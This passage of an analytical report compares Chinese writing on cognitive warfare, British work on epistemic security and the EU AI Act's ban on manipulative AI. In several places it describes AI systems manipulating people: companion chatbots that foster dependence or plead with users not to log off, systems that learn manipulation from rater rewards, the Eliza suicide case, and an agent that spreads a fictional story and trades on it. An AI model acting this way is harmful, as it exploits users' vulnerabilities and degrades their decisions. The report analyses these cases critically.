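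The early steps are routine for any large online platform, including Chinese ones. The evidence for the later steps is weaker. Chu and Zhu credit Western messages with a steady fall in Russian public support for the war, but casualties and economic hardship could have had the same effect. Guo and Zhang blame American infiltration for consumerism, hedonism and the worship of money in China, but decades of rapid growth in a market economy could explain these on their own. They also object that ChatGPT's answers in effect support American attacks on China. That may be so, but a model trained mostly on English texts could give such answers without direction from the US government.

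### From defence to "cognitive sovereignty"

Chinese military writing on cognition discussed attack from early on. In 2014, a year after Zeng Huafeng coined his defensive term, the Academy of Military Sciences published a book on "mind superiority", which Darbey describes as shaping or even controlling an enemy's thinking and decisions. Zeng himself regards seizing control of the brain as the highest form of information warfare. Naganuma found from articles in the armed forces' newspaper that the aim is to make an opponent submit with little or no fighting, and that the contest continues in peacetime.

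More recently, civilian institutions have presented the subject to foreign audiences. On 7 September 2025 the Xinhua Institute, a think tank of the state news agency, released "Colonization of the Mind" at a forum in Kunming. More than 500 guests from 110 countries received copies, according to Lingua Sinica's *Cognitive Warfare 101*. In December the institute reissued the text in a book published in Chinese and English (Xinhua, 2025).

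The institute accuses the United States of waging a campaign of ideological conquest since its founding and of now using AI to do so. According to Xinhua's summary of the report (2025), Washington's control of internet infrastructure, social media platforms and algorithms lets it steer world opinion with unprecedented precision by suppressing dissent and amplifying views favourable to America. The institute's main concern is the "spiritual independence" of nations. It says long exposure to American ideas has brainwashed some elites in developing countries, who now serve American interests and no longer believe in their own nations.

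Some of its examples are sound. American politicians justified the invasion of Iraq with a false claim about weapons of mass destruction, and Congress provides most of the money for the National Endowment for Democracy, which supports political groups abroad. These cases show that Washington tries to influence foreign opinion, sometimes with falsehoods, but they do not support the institute's claim that American newspapers, think tanks and charities follow directions from one centre. That description fits the institute better, because it belongs to a state news agency.

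The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, notes in *Decoding Beijing's 'Colonization of the Mind' Narrative* that most of the accusations were old. It argues that the theory helps Chinese commentators blame foreigners for problems at home. In 2024, when a married couple's quarrel went viral in China, a well-known journalist suggested that the wife's online supporters were "foreign forces" or under their influence. An academic in Beijing has claimed that people doubt traditional Chinese medicine only because of ideas that America implanted. The foundation's examples all come from individuals, so they don't show how the government uses the theory.

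In *Cognitive Warfare in Great Power Competition* (2026), Wang Wen and Ding Zhuang, who work at a Renmin University think tank in Beijing, propose a Chinese system for both attack and defence. They argue that the West is attempting a "soft subversion" of China by eroding its shared values and political identity, and that China responds badly because it lacks its own concepts and depends on foreign theories. They want China to move from "passive defense" to "cognitive sovereignty" through measures that include central coordination, home-grown concepts and changes to how universities judge academic work.

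Judging by these measures, cognitive sovereignty means that China would produce the ideas its people use to think about politics, which goes far beyond protecting them from bots and forged videos. A Chinese political scientist who analyses the country with theories learned from American textbooks might weaken cognitive sovereignty without deceiving anyone or working for a foreign power. The proposal would also give think tanks and their staff more work, which may have made it more attractive to the people who wrote it.

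### The charge against the United States

Most English-language accounts of Chinese cognitive warfare come from the defence establishments of China's rivals or from writers close to them, who have reasons to treat the most threatening texts as typical. In the sponsored article *How Beijing Repackages U.S. Public Diplomacy as "Cognitive Warfare"*, Strategic Resilience Group calls the Xinhua report a "canon text" for China's elites, partners and military. Takagi (2026) is more restrained in *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan*. He found that theoretical essays published in the Chinese armed forces' newspaper in 2023 and 2024 deal mainly with practical uses of AI, such as decision support and unmanned weapons. He concludes that China's most ambitious ideas, such as directly manipulating enemy leaders, remain largely theoretical.

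Chinese authors reply that the United States does what it accuses China of doing. Documents support the historical part of this charge. Guo and Zhang quote an American National Security Council paper from the early Cold War that defines psychological warfare as the planned use of propaganda to influence hostile foreign groups. They also cite an American plan to publicise the 1959 uprising in Tibet as widely as possible. In March 2024 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded to a report that Donald Trump had authorised the CIA to discredit China by saying that the United States had spread false information about China for years.

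Some American writers come close to agreeing about the intention. Advocates of cognitive warfare writing in Small Wars Journal (2026) want the United States to be able to change an adversary's beliefs, attitudes and values. *(Chinese) Think tank report exposes U.S. mind colonization* (2025), a commentary on the Xinhua report in the same journal, treats the report as proof that American political warfare worked in the Cold War and calls for the return of broadcasters such as Voice of America.

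The evidence for a large and well-organised American campaign today is weaker. Guo and Zhang assert that the United States put cognitive warfare on a par with physical combat in its 2022 security strategy. But the advocates in Small Wars Journal cite a recent Senate committee assessment that the Pentagon lacks both the strategic clarity and the capability for an effective campaign. Guo and Zhang also count reports of forced labour in Xinjiang as cognitive warfare and dismiss them as lies. If any of those reports is accurate, Guo and Zhang are treating accurate reporting as an attack, as Pashentsev's network did with some criticism of Chinese AI.

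Some Chinese scholars blame other countries as well as the United States. *National Information Warfare in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Yang Nan, 2025) describes both the United States and Russia as building AI into their information warfare. Jia and Wang expect generative AI to make cognitive warfare more effective for many kinds of international actors and to increase the risk of conflict between states.

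### Official warnings and the AI safety framework

Articles by professors show what people are allowed to argue in China, but only sometimes what the government will do. According to Geopolitechs, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, many academic debates about governing AI have had little influence on policy. Texts from state bodies are better evidence of what the government plans to do.

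On 16 July 2025 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned the public that AI could become a "hidden weapon". According to Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025), the ministry said that hostile foreign forces had used deepfake videos to mislead the Chinese public and cause panic. It also said that biased data or manipulated algorithms could produce ideologically skewed content, which anti-China forces could use to incite unrest. The ministry considered the danger greatest in the first hours or days of a sensitive incident, when emotions run high and rumours fill gaps in public knowledge.

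The point about timing is sensible and would apply in any country. But a government can also create such gaps by withholding information. According to Global Times, the ministry recommends vigilance and security awareness; the article doesn't mention faster official disclosure. The ministry accuses "certain Western countries" of running large numbers of accounts that exploit gender conflict and labour disputes, but the article names none of the countries and identifies none of the videos. Foreign accounts may well have inflamed these disputes. But Chinese workers also have disputes with their employers that don't involve foreigners, and an official could use the warning to treat their complaints as foreign interference.

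TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and is more concerned with products. Its 2024 framework had a section on "cognitive risks" that covered information cocoons and cognitive warfare, and it listed ideological security among the things AI-generated content could threaten. The military vocabulary had therefore reached civilian regulators by then. The framework's main technical remedy for cognitive warfare was only more research on detecting AI-generated content. The committee also wanted strict measures against the abuse of systems that profile users' identity, preferences and "personal mindset".

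AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which followed on 15 September 2025, gives more attention to how AI can affect its users even when no attacker is involved. It warns that products built on human-like interaction can make users emotionally dependent and so shape their behaviour (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). It also warns that reliance on AI could erode people's capacity for independent learning, research and creative work (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). The framework adds a third category of risk, for AI's wider effects on society, and grades all risks on a five-step scale from low to extremely serious, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European standards project in China.

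Here an ordinary commercial product harms its user, which is much closer to Western worries about manipulation than anything in the Xinhua report. But the framework also protects the social order. It repeats a warning from 2024 that AI is upending conventional views on employment, childbirth and education. If a user became so attached to a companion chatbot that they lost interest in marriage, a psychologist might worry about the user's loneliness, but under the framework an official could also object to the effect on the birth rate.

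Framework 2.0 is not binding. Sheehan and Singer see it more as a guide for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and companies than as diplomacy. They note that some standards implementing the first version, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect within about a year. They also observe that China's binding AI rules have been driven mainly by the aim of controlling politically sensitive content. Ideological security therefore has the most legal weight of the concepts in this section, while "cognitive sovereignty" remains a proposal by two scholars.

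Concern about dependence has since grown. In May 2026 TC260 issued ethics guidelines that list overreliance among AI's effects on individual perceptions and social values, according to SESEC's translation of the *Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026). Binding measures on human-like interaction services, AI that imitates a person and offers continuing emotional interaction, took effect that July, according to a weekly bulletin from a Chinese national engineering centre for industrial control security (2026). Xinhua (2026) reported that TC260 released a third version of the framework on 14 September 2026. The preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) focuses on AI agents, automated cyberattacks and systems that improve themselves, but the framework keeps the three categories of risk.

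### Common ground with Russia, and differences

Chinese readers can now compare these ideas with the Russian one because the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting (2024) published a Chinese version of the Pashentsev network's report on the BRICS countries. Writers in both countries treat influence on the mind as a matter of national security and usually place the main attacker in the West. A true statement can also count as harmful under ideological security, as it can under Barishpolets's definition of psychological security.

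Some Chinese writers distinguish sharply between cognitive and psychological warfare. Zeng Qingxiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, whom Darbey cites, says that psychological warfare targets soldiers, while cognitive warfare targets everyone in a country and how they interpret information. The Russian concept also covers the whole population, so this breadth does not distinguish the Chinese concept from it.

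The two governments differ more clearly in what they want to preserve. Russia's information security doctrines refer to patriotic traditions, moral values and political stability. Chinese ideological security also protects the doctrine of a particular party, so a citizen who loves China and its traditions but rejects the party's version of socialism is still a problem. The party also has more means of putting its concept into practice. Naganuma finds that China involves party, military and government bodies in shaping its narratives more than Russia does, and can use the party's wide network of organisations. He thinks both countries have had trouble with foreign languages, and that Chinese operations will become considerably harder to counter if generative AI solves this problem.

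The two literatures also differ on unintended harm. Framework 2.0 would count a lonely user's growing attachment to an honestly marketed companion app as a social and ethical risk. Barishpolets's broad definition might cover this case too, but Pashentsev's three-level scheme would exclude it unless someone had built or used the app to do harm.

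## Epistemic security in Britain and other democracies

Unlike the Russian and Chinese concepts, epistemic security protects the process by which a society finds things out, which can work well even if citizens disagree about nearly everything. Seger and colleagues set out the main early version of the concept in October 2020. They worked with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and with the defence ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

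### Three stages and four trends

Their report calls a society epistemically secure if it reliably averts threats to the processes by which people produce, distribute and assess reliable information. Suppose a chemical leaks into a town's water supply. A laboratory has to test the water (production), the water company and the local newspaper have to pass on the result (distribution), and residents have to decide whether to believe it (assessment). Residents will keep drinking the contaminated water if any stage fails.

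Under this definition, a mayor who hides the test result does the same kind of harm as a prankster who forges one. In *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, CSER, the Cambridge research centre that led the work, blames slow responses to Covid-19 on the "muzzling" of important sources as well as on misinformation. Epistemic security is also a collective good. The researchers value it because a society needs it to act together in an emergency. People who disagree about what the crisis is, or about whether the proposed response works, are less likely to cooperate.

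The report describes four trends that weaken the process:

- Adversaries can spread false information more easily than before, and so can "blunderers", who mean no harm.
- People have more information than they can attend to, so publishers trade accuracy for whatever catches the eye.
- Closed communities form quickly online and reject anything that challenges their views.
- Recommendation algorithms and language-processing systems make it harder to judge how trustworthy a source is.

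None of the four needs a foreign enemy. In *Exploring epistemic security*, Seger gives the example of an unplanned stampede at London's Oxford Circus in 2017. Two men shouted at each other on an underground platform, false reports of gunshots spread on Twitter, and shoppers who already feared terrorism ran.

To see how such weaknesses combine, the researchers held workshops on six imaginary crises, including a pandemic, an economic collapse and a state fake news campaign. In the sixth, which they called "epistemic babble", the public could no longer tell truth from fiction. For each crisis they mapped the people trying to make it worse, the people trying to contain it and the groups caught in between, and marked the points where someone could intervene. They preferred maps to a list of threats because solving one problem can worsen another. For instance, a messaging app that limits forwarding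 to slow rumours also slows an evacuation order.

### The information supply chain

The British think tank Demos turned this research into demands on government. Its *Epistemic security 2029* (2025) describes an "information supply chain" with four points of vulnerability: the shift of communication online, weakened news organisations, a higher risk of foreign influence, and gaps in regulation. Comparing information to goods draws attention to its suppliers. If a town's only newspaper closes, residents may stop hearing about a corrupt council even though no one has lied to them.

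Demos made five recommendations: a new analysis of the threats, clearer responsibility within government, new regulation, media policy that supports the domestic supply of news that matters to democracy, and better protection for elections and candidates. The election measures include a way of publicly identifying suspected foreign influence and limits on political advertising. AI is only one of many concerns, and a government could carry out most of the programme without mentioning AI.

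The supply chain comparison makes the problem look more technical than it is. Inspectors can test a batch of milk for bacteria by a method that farmers and shops both accept, but no similarly accepted test exists for a claim about immigration or the public debt.

*Epistemic Security* (2026), a successor published that August by the think tank Demos, says that Britain's information environment is becoming more vulnerable and calls for action across government departments. It also says the next government must confront "unaccountable corporate power". The Russian and Chinese texts mostly blame foreign states, whereas Demos also blames companies and British regulators.

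### A bank run, step by step

In September 2025, Demos and the Alan Turing Institute's security centre brought together 30 experts from industry, universities and government to work through four crisis scenarios. Seger (2026) published the results the following January in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*. In one scenario, a far-right group carries out a chemical attack and forged videos blame a minority for it. In another, corrupted digital records bring down the legal system, and in a third, a foreign technological power exploits Britain's dependence on its infrastructure. The fourth is a bank run, which Seger (2026) sets out in stages in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*.

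In this scenario, agents of a hostile state gradually wear down confidence in British banks with exaggerated but plausible reports, troll accounts and targeted disinformation. Investigators then discover small thefts from bank accounts. The attackers present these real thefts as proof of a cover-up, and people stop believing official reassurances. Deepfakes of trusted financial figures spread the panic through social media and messaging apps. So many customers try to move their money that the banks' systems cannot cope. Finally, one bank needs emergency help from the Treasury, which the public takes as confirmation that the banks are collapsing.

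AI's clearest role is in the deepfakes. It could also help with the thefts, since Seger notes that AI agents now outperform highly skilled hackers. But the assessment stage fails before the deepfakes appear, when people stop believing reassurances that are still true. Distribution fails later, when apps and customer phone lines go down and people cannot check their balances.

Customers' withdrawals eventually make the rumour true. A customer who withdraws money because everyone else is doing so may be reasoning well, so defining manipulation as bypassing reason would miss much of the harm. A ban on false statements would cover the deepfakes but not the slanted reporting of real thefts.

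Seger offers a precedent for the rumours. In 2019, false WhatsApp messages about Metro Bank led customers to withdraw money, helped by a real fall in the bank's share price. But the bank stayed solvent, and the rumour spread without AI. The evidence for AI's role is weaker. Seger cites deepfakes of the consumer finance expert Martin Lewis, which led one person to put £76,000 into a non-existent investment fund. Defrauding one investor is much easier than panicking a country, where banks, broadcasters and Lewis himself would issue denials.

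### Harm without a deceived user

A persuasive AI system can damage this process without making anyone believe a falsehood. Suppose a reader believes 90% of the true reports they see and 20% of the false ones. For months they use a chatbot that answers every news story with reasons to distrust its publisher, and by the end they believe 20% of both. The reader accepts no more falsehoods than before, so a count of deceived users would show no harm. But they now reject most true reports, and a report's accuracy no longer affects whether they believe it.

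Everything the chatbot told them may have been correct, since every newspaper has made mistakes, but it made a source that errs once a month look the same as one that errs every day. Some propagandists want this effect. In *A system under strain* (2026), a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, chief executive Chris Morris writes that confusion itself has sometimes become the strategy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the term "epistemic learned helplessness" for when people give up looking for the truth because checking has become too hard.

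Knowing that forgery is possible can also lead people to doubt genuine evidence. Seger (2022) points to claims that videos were faked, which helped to justify a coup in Gabon and to clear a Malaysian cabinet minister. In both cases the damage came from the allegation of fakery, which is easy to make.

Google DeepMind's researchers also use the term "process harm", but they mean harm to one person's deliberation. A companion chatbot that begs a lonely user not to log off may manipulate that user badly without affecting the country's supply of reliable information, so protecting epistemic security would do little to help that user.

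### AI agents as sources

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, define an epistemic AI agent as a system that pursues goals, such as acquiring knowledge, without sustained human input and actively shapes the information around it. Such an agent might decide for itself what to investigate, write up the result and publish it where people and other agents will find it, whereas an ordinary propaganda bot posts what its operator wants. The researchers foresee roles for these agents including scientist, journalist, archivist and companion.

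In one of their examples, a false story spreads without a propagandist. A user asks an AI agent for a report on market sentiment, and the agent includes a fictional story from social media about a company's coming collapse. Other AI systems take in the report and repeat the story. A person who then checks it finds several sources that agree, all of them based on the same fiction. An agent able to trade could even sell the company's shares, and the falling price would seem to confirm the story.

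The outcome resembles the Demos bank run, but without a hostile state. Whoever wrote the fiction may not have intended to fool anyone, the user asked a reasonable question, and each agent passed on what it found. Pashentsev's scheme, which requires malicious use, would not classify this as a threat. It is clearly a threat to epistemic security, although it is not obvious who is to blame. A regulator would have to choose among the company that built the first agent, the companies whose agents repeated the story, and the user who relied on them.

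Even accurate AI agents could weaken a society's ability to correct its errors. Marchal and colleagues fear that people will lose the habit of reasoning for themselves, and that agents trained on overlapping data will lead everyone to frame problems in the same ways. Perry, in *New UK Prime Minister Should Elevate Defending Democracy Taskforce to Tackle Bots*, adds that citizens with agents may no longer need to enter shared online spaces. People catch many errors by looking into a question separately and comparing what they found. If millions of them have consulted the same model, fewer will challenge its rare mistakes.

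The same paper argues that agents could also bring large benefits, such as pointing out a fallacy in a politician's speech or helping a patient put better questions to a doctor. It therefore proposes that agents record the evidence behind each claim and state what would prove the claim wrong. It also proposes signed credentials for agents and "knowledge sanctuaries", which are human-vetted collections of scientific, historical and cultural material. It concedes that credentials show who made something but not whether it is true, and that bad actors could point to a missing label to cast doubt on genuine material. All eight authors work for Google, which sells AI models, and the paper discusses how to make such agents trustworthy more than whether to deploy them.

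### Who decides which sources are reliable

Critics of epistemic security object that somebody has to decide which information is reliable, and that a government with this power could become the kind of arbiter of truth that democracies condemn elsewhere. The 2020 recommendations gave them good grounds. CSER mentions, as possible measures, penalties for knowingly spreading false or misleading information, fines for news organisations that skip minimum fact-checking, and certificates for responsible sources. It also suggests monitoring "emerging claims and narratives that could undermine collective action" in a crisis, wording that would also suit China's Ministry of State Security, which warns about rumours during sensitive incidents.

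Official knowledge also changes. CSER lists false claims about face coverings among pandemic misinformation, but governments revised their advice on masks during 2020. A body that certified sources based on whether they agreed with official guidance would have had to reverse some of its decisions within months.

Defenders can answer that the proposed standard applies to a source's methods. CSER would certify a source that had done all it practicably could to distribute "true and well-founded information", so a newspaper that checked carefully and still got a story wrong would keep its certificate. CSER adds that any effort to promote reliable information has to work across communities with different ideas of what makes information true and useful. Marchal and colleagues go further, calling centralised moderation "fraught" because standards of evidence and authority vary between cultures.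 They propose agreeing, as a minimum, that systems for sharing knowledge should be transparent, accountable, open to revision and not under a single owner.

This reply reduces the danger but does not remove it, since officials who dislike a newspaper can find fault with its methods as easily as with its conclusions. It works better for measures such as funding media literacy lessons or requiring a signature that shows where a video came from, because a ministry can take them without ruling on whether any claim is true. Fining a publisher for spreading falsehoods requires such a ruling.

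Demos's recent proposals have moved towards the safer kind. Seger's seven priorities in 2026 are local news, media literacy, proof of where content and data come from, cybersecurity, AI risk management, crisis protocols for online platforms, and government preparedness. They do not include fines for falsehood or certificates for newspapers. Crisis protocols could still bring the problem back. Full Fact, for instance, wants large platforms to give "high-quality" information more prominence during high-risk periods. It asks for clear criteria and transparent thresholds, but someone still has to apply them, and fact-checkers such as Full Fact would probably gain influence from such a rule.

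Another reply is that a few powerful people already decide what the public sees. *Why We Need Epistemic Rights* argues that concentrated ownership has left fewer gatekeepers with more power, citing Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. This is a good reason to hold platforms to account, but a weaker reason to give similar power to a minister, who also has police and prosecutors.

The concept's best protection against abuse is that it counts official secrecy as a threat. Seger traces the 2024 riots that began in Southport, in north-west England, partly to slow official reporting of a violent attack. Fabricated stories about the attacker's identity spread in the meantime and fuelled violence against Muslims and migrants. CAMD's *Demos reports on framework for tackling* summarises a related proposal by Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, and the academic Natalie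 Martin. They hold that democracy works only if people can see, and trust, that verification, deliberation and accountability are taking place. A government that silenced its critics would fail this test even if it corrected every false rumour. But the protection works only if someone outside government can apply the test.

In the philosophy dissertation *The Ethics of Cognitive Security*, Buzzell (2023) wanted to interest more scholars in the question of when states may use their power against information threats. The philosopher Nguyen gives a reason to distrust the word "security" in this field. People have to take mental shortcuts and trust one another to make sense of the world, so they can't be perfectly secure. A government that promised perfect security would therefore always have a reason to intervene.

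### Whether the alarm is justified

Sceptics say there is more alarm about misinformation than the evidence supports. Much of the British case for concern does consist of imagined crises, opinion polls and single incidents. Seger writes that earlier exercises of this kind anticipated communication failures during Covid-19 and events resembling the Southport riots. But the 2020 report came out when the pandemic was well under way, and workshop participants who imagine many disasters will probably come close to a real one eventually.

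The polls mostly measure worry. In a March 2026 YouGov poll for Full Fact, 80% of British adults said they were concerned about political misinformation. Of those, 27% (about 22% of all adults) said it had negatively affected how likely they were to vote. People are poor judges of what causes their own behaviour, so this is weak evidence that misinformation reduces turnout. In the same poll, 86% distrusted political parties to provide accurate information, but distrust of parties long predates AI-generated video.

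Seger accepted part of this criticism in advance. In 2022 she wrote that the world was in one respect more epistemically secure than ever, because science produces more knowledge and technology makes it easier to share. In *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, Seger (2023) bases the case for action on a rising threshold, the level of epistemic security that a society needs to handle the risks it faces. She argues that the case doesn't depend on a dire present or on much worse threats to come. If the risks grow harder to manage, the threshold can rise above a society's ability to sort true from false, even if that ability is constant or improving. For example, a town that can organise a flood defence may be unable to organise a response to an engineered virus.

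The argument is coherent, but nobody has a way to measure either quantity, so nobody can show whether Britain has fallen below the threshold. Marchal and colleagues admit that measuring a society's collective epistemic health is an open problem. The argument also supports spending on anything that helps people coordinate, such as emergency broadcasting, at least as strongly as it supports rules for persuasive AI.

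Doctorow (2026), in *The actual epistemic crisis*, accepts that AI is an "epistemic disaster" but calls its assault on reality an opportunistic infection, one that takes hold in an already weakened body. If he is right, labelling synthetic video would treat a symptom rather than the cause. Much of Demos's programme concerns local news and trust in institutions, which suggests that it partly agrees. Seger reports that only 43% of Britons consider their government trustworthy, and the rest would be receptive to rumours of a banking cover-up.

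Exaggerated alarm can also harm epistemic security. If officials and charities keep telling people that any video might be fake, some will start treating every video as fake. In the Full Fact poll, only 3% felt very confident that they could tell genuine political information online from fake. Warnings help if they teach people which sources to trust, but they do damage if they only make people more suspicious.

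### The term and the governments

There is little sign that any government has adopted "epistemic security" as an official term. The British state came closest when its defence laboratory helped with the 2020 report. Ministers have since expressed the same concern in other words. The junior technology minister, Narayan (2026), referred to the "integrity and security of our democratic processes" in *Internet*, a written answer to Parliament in May 2026. The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Correspondence with the Minister for AI and Online Safety* (2026) shows the government relying on the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to act against foreign interference, and on a National Security Online Information Team that monitors threats. The Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) called for a National Counter Disinformation Centre in March 2026.

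Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a similar plan, for a National Centre for Information Defence, at the United Nations on 22 September 2026. The centre is to "detect, attribute and disrupt" disinformation from hostile states, and the Cabinet Office is leading the early work with intelligence agencies, police and social media companies (Martin, 2026). Burnham accused Russian agencies of forging the branding of 28 British organisations, including the BBC, and of amplifying far-right narratives (*UK PM Andy Burnham Tells UN*, 2026).

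The plan takes up only part of what Seger and Demos asked for. The task Burnham described covers foreign attackers but not slow official disclosure, failing local newspapers or the design of platforms. In blaming foreigners, the plan is closer to Russia's 2016 doctrine than to the 2020 report. The two kinds of Russian activity also call for different treatment, because a forged BBC logo is fake whoever made it, while a "far-right narrative" may be the sincere opinion of British voters even when foreigners amplify it. Critics were quick to call the centre a "Ministry of Truth", according to *UK plan to create ‘disinformation’ center branded by critics as Orwellian* (2026), an article in the partisan American outlet Human Events. Burnham has given few details, so it is too early to know whether the centre will only trace foreign operations or also judge what Britons say.

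Outside Britain, the term has spread mainly among organisations that support journalism. GFMD's *Epistemic security*, part of a guide to the OECD's principles on aid to the media, distinguishes it from "information integrity", which concerns the quality of content, while epistemic security concerns the stability of the system that produces knowledge. Governments elsewhere use other terms. The European Union refers to foreign information manipulation and interference, and Sweden has an agency for "psychological defence", a name that resembles Russian terminology.

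## Manipulation in European AI law

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some AI practices, and its first two bans concern manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. The Act's manipulation rules mainly protect a person who is making a decision, while epistemic security protects the way a society finds things out.

### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. Under this definition, a friend who quietly leaves a good book on your table does not manipulate you, because the friend exploits no weakness, and neither does a pushy salesman who exploits your weaknesses openly. The three philosophers accept that manipulation can cost people money, but they consider the damage to autonomy deeper.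 On their view, an advertiser who manipulates someone into a purchase harms that person even if the purchase turns out well.

One example in *Online Manipulation* (2019) comes from journalists who found that Facebook let advertisers reach teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless". An advertisement for a diet product might contain nothing false and still be manipulative because of its timing, which the teenager has no way of noticing.

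*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites Michael Klenk's 2022 argument that manipulation need not be hidden. A guilt trip that everyone recognises is an obvious candidate for manipulation in the open. Klenk describes manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator wants a certain effect but doesn't care whether the method shows the target any real reason to act. This account fits AI well, because a chatbot trained only to keep users talking could manipulate them without concealing anything. But it may cover too much, since the writer of a catchy advertising jingle is careless in the same way.

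European lawmakers first treated manipulation as something close to hidden influence, then moved away from that idea. The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques that were intended to distort behaviour and led to physical or psychological harm. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) found that the draft matched only some of the conditions in a common philosophical account, in which a manipulator acts intentionally, covertly and for selfish ends, and exploits a vulnerability.

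According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament then widened the ban to include manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, financial harm, and unintended distortion of behaviour. *Recital 29* of the Act's preamble also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist. The final law therefore no longer requires the target to be unaware, which brings it closer to Klenk's account.

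### The conditions of Article 5(1)(a)

On 4 February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on prohibited AI practices. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the bans (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). But they are the most detailed official account of what the ban on manipulation means.

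The ban applies to placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it, so it covers both the company that provides the system and an organisation that uses it. According to the European Commission, people who use a system for purely personal purposes are exempt, but criminals cannot claim that exemption. The Act also excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army's psychological operations would fall outside it.

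The prohibition covers only systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. An image flashed too quickly for the viewer to notice is subliminal, and a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to defraud someone is deceptive. The Act does not define "purposefully manipulative", but the Commission reads it as covering techniques that are designed to undermine people's free choice or objectively aim to do so. These techniques typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or a difficult situation.

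According to the Commission, no person needs to have intended the manipulation, although the word "purposefully" suggests otherwise. A system may learn to manipulate from its training data, or because human raters rewarded answers that manipulated them. The Commission is more lenient about accidental errors, so a chatbot that sometimes invents facts will usually not count as deceptive if its provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

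The technique must also have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, which means changing it substantially. The Commission borrows from consumer law here. A regulator only has to prove that the technique was likely to change behaviour, not that it did. The regulator usually judges this by the effect on the average member of the group that the system affects. If a system tailors its messages to one person, the regulator may consider the effect on that person instead. This is sensible, because the average user's reaction is weak evidence of how a message affects the person it was written for.

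For the ban to apply, an AI system must distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, causing them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. The guidelines mention the formation of opinions and beliefs, but the Act requires a decision. The ban therefore may apply if a chatbot's falsehood leads a user to stop taking a medicine, but probably does not if the user believes the falsehood without acting on it.

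Finally, the ban applies only if the decision does someone significant harm or probably will. The victim can be the person who made the decision, somebody else or a whole group. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small effects add up over time. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't count as significant harm. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI companion makes users emotionally dependent in a way that could lead to suicide, which does count. In another, a companion is human-like and engaging but unlikely to cause unhealthy attachment, so it remains lawful.

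There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique through the decision to the harm, which the Future of Privacy Forum counts as a separate condition. Providers are not responsible for outside factors that they could not reasonably foresee, such as a crisis in a user's private life. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), which works from a 2023 draft, argues that foreseeability in effect replaces intention. It cites the case of a Belgian man who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, and argues that providers can foresee similar cases now that such cases are public. If regulators accept this argument, each publicized case will make it harder for providers to claim that later, similar harms were unforeseeable.

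### A banned chatbot and a lawful deception

The European Commission describes a well-being chatbot that pushes some users into dangerous amounts of exercise. It also describes security training in which an AI system imitates a phishing attack (a fraudulent message that tricks people into giving something away). The table applies the conditions to both examples, with a few details added.

| Condition | Well-being chatbot | Phishing exercise |
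|---|---|---|
| Technique | Exploits users' individual vulnerabilities | Exploits biases without the employees' knowledge |
| Objective or effect | Effect only, since the provider wanted to improve health | Objective, since the trainer wants employees to fall for the message |
| Distorted behaviour | Users exercise without resting or drinking water | Employees click on a fake link |
| Impaired decision | Users follow advice whose danger they don't grasp | Employees don't know who sent the message |
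| Significant harm | A heart attack or another serious health problem | None |
| Result | Banned, if the provider took no adequate precautions | Lawful |

The phishing exercise meets every condition except the last. If a criminal used the same message to empty an employee's savings account, the last condition would be met too.

Another of the Commission's examples is harder to reconcile with the ban's stated purpose of protecting autonomy. The Commission considers it lawful for a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to get its users to stop smoking, because the benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort of quitting. For Susser and his co-authors, hidden influence that exploits a weakness harms the smoker's autonomy whether or not the smoker's health improves. Under the guidelines, a developer may override people's choices in this way as long as nobody is likely to suffer significant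 harm.

The requirement of significant harm has a reasonable defence. Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission wants regulators to read the ban narrowly for that reason. Fines of this size would be out of proportion to a hidden nudge towards better health. Other laws also apply below the threshold. EU consumer law does not require significant harm, and the Digital Services Act bans deceptive interface design on online platforms.

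### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The system must again have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. But a regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired the victim's ability to make an informed decision. According to the European Commission, this is because the people concerned already have a reduced capacity to make such decisions.

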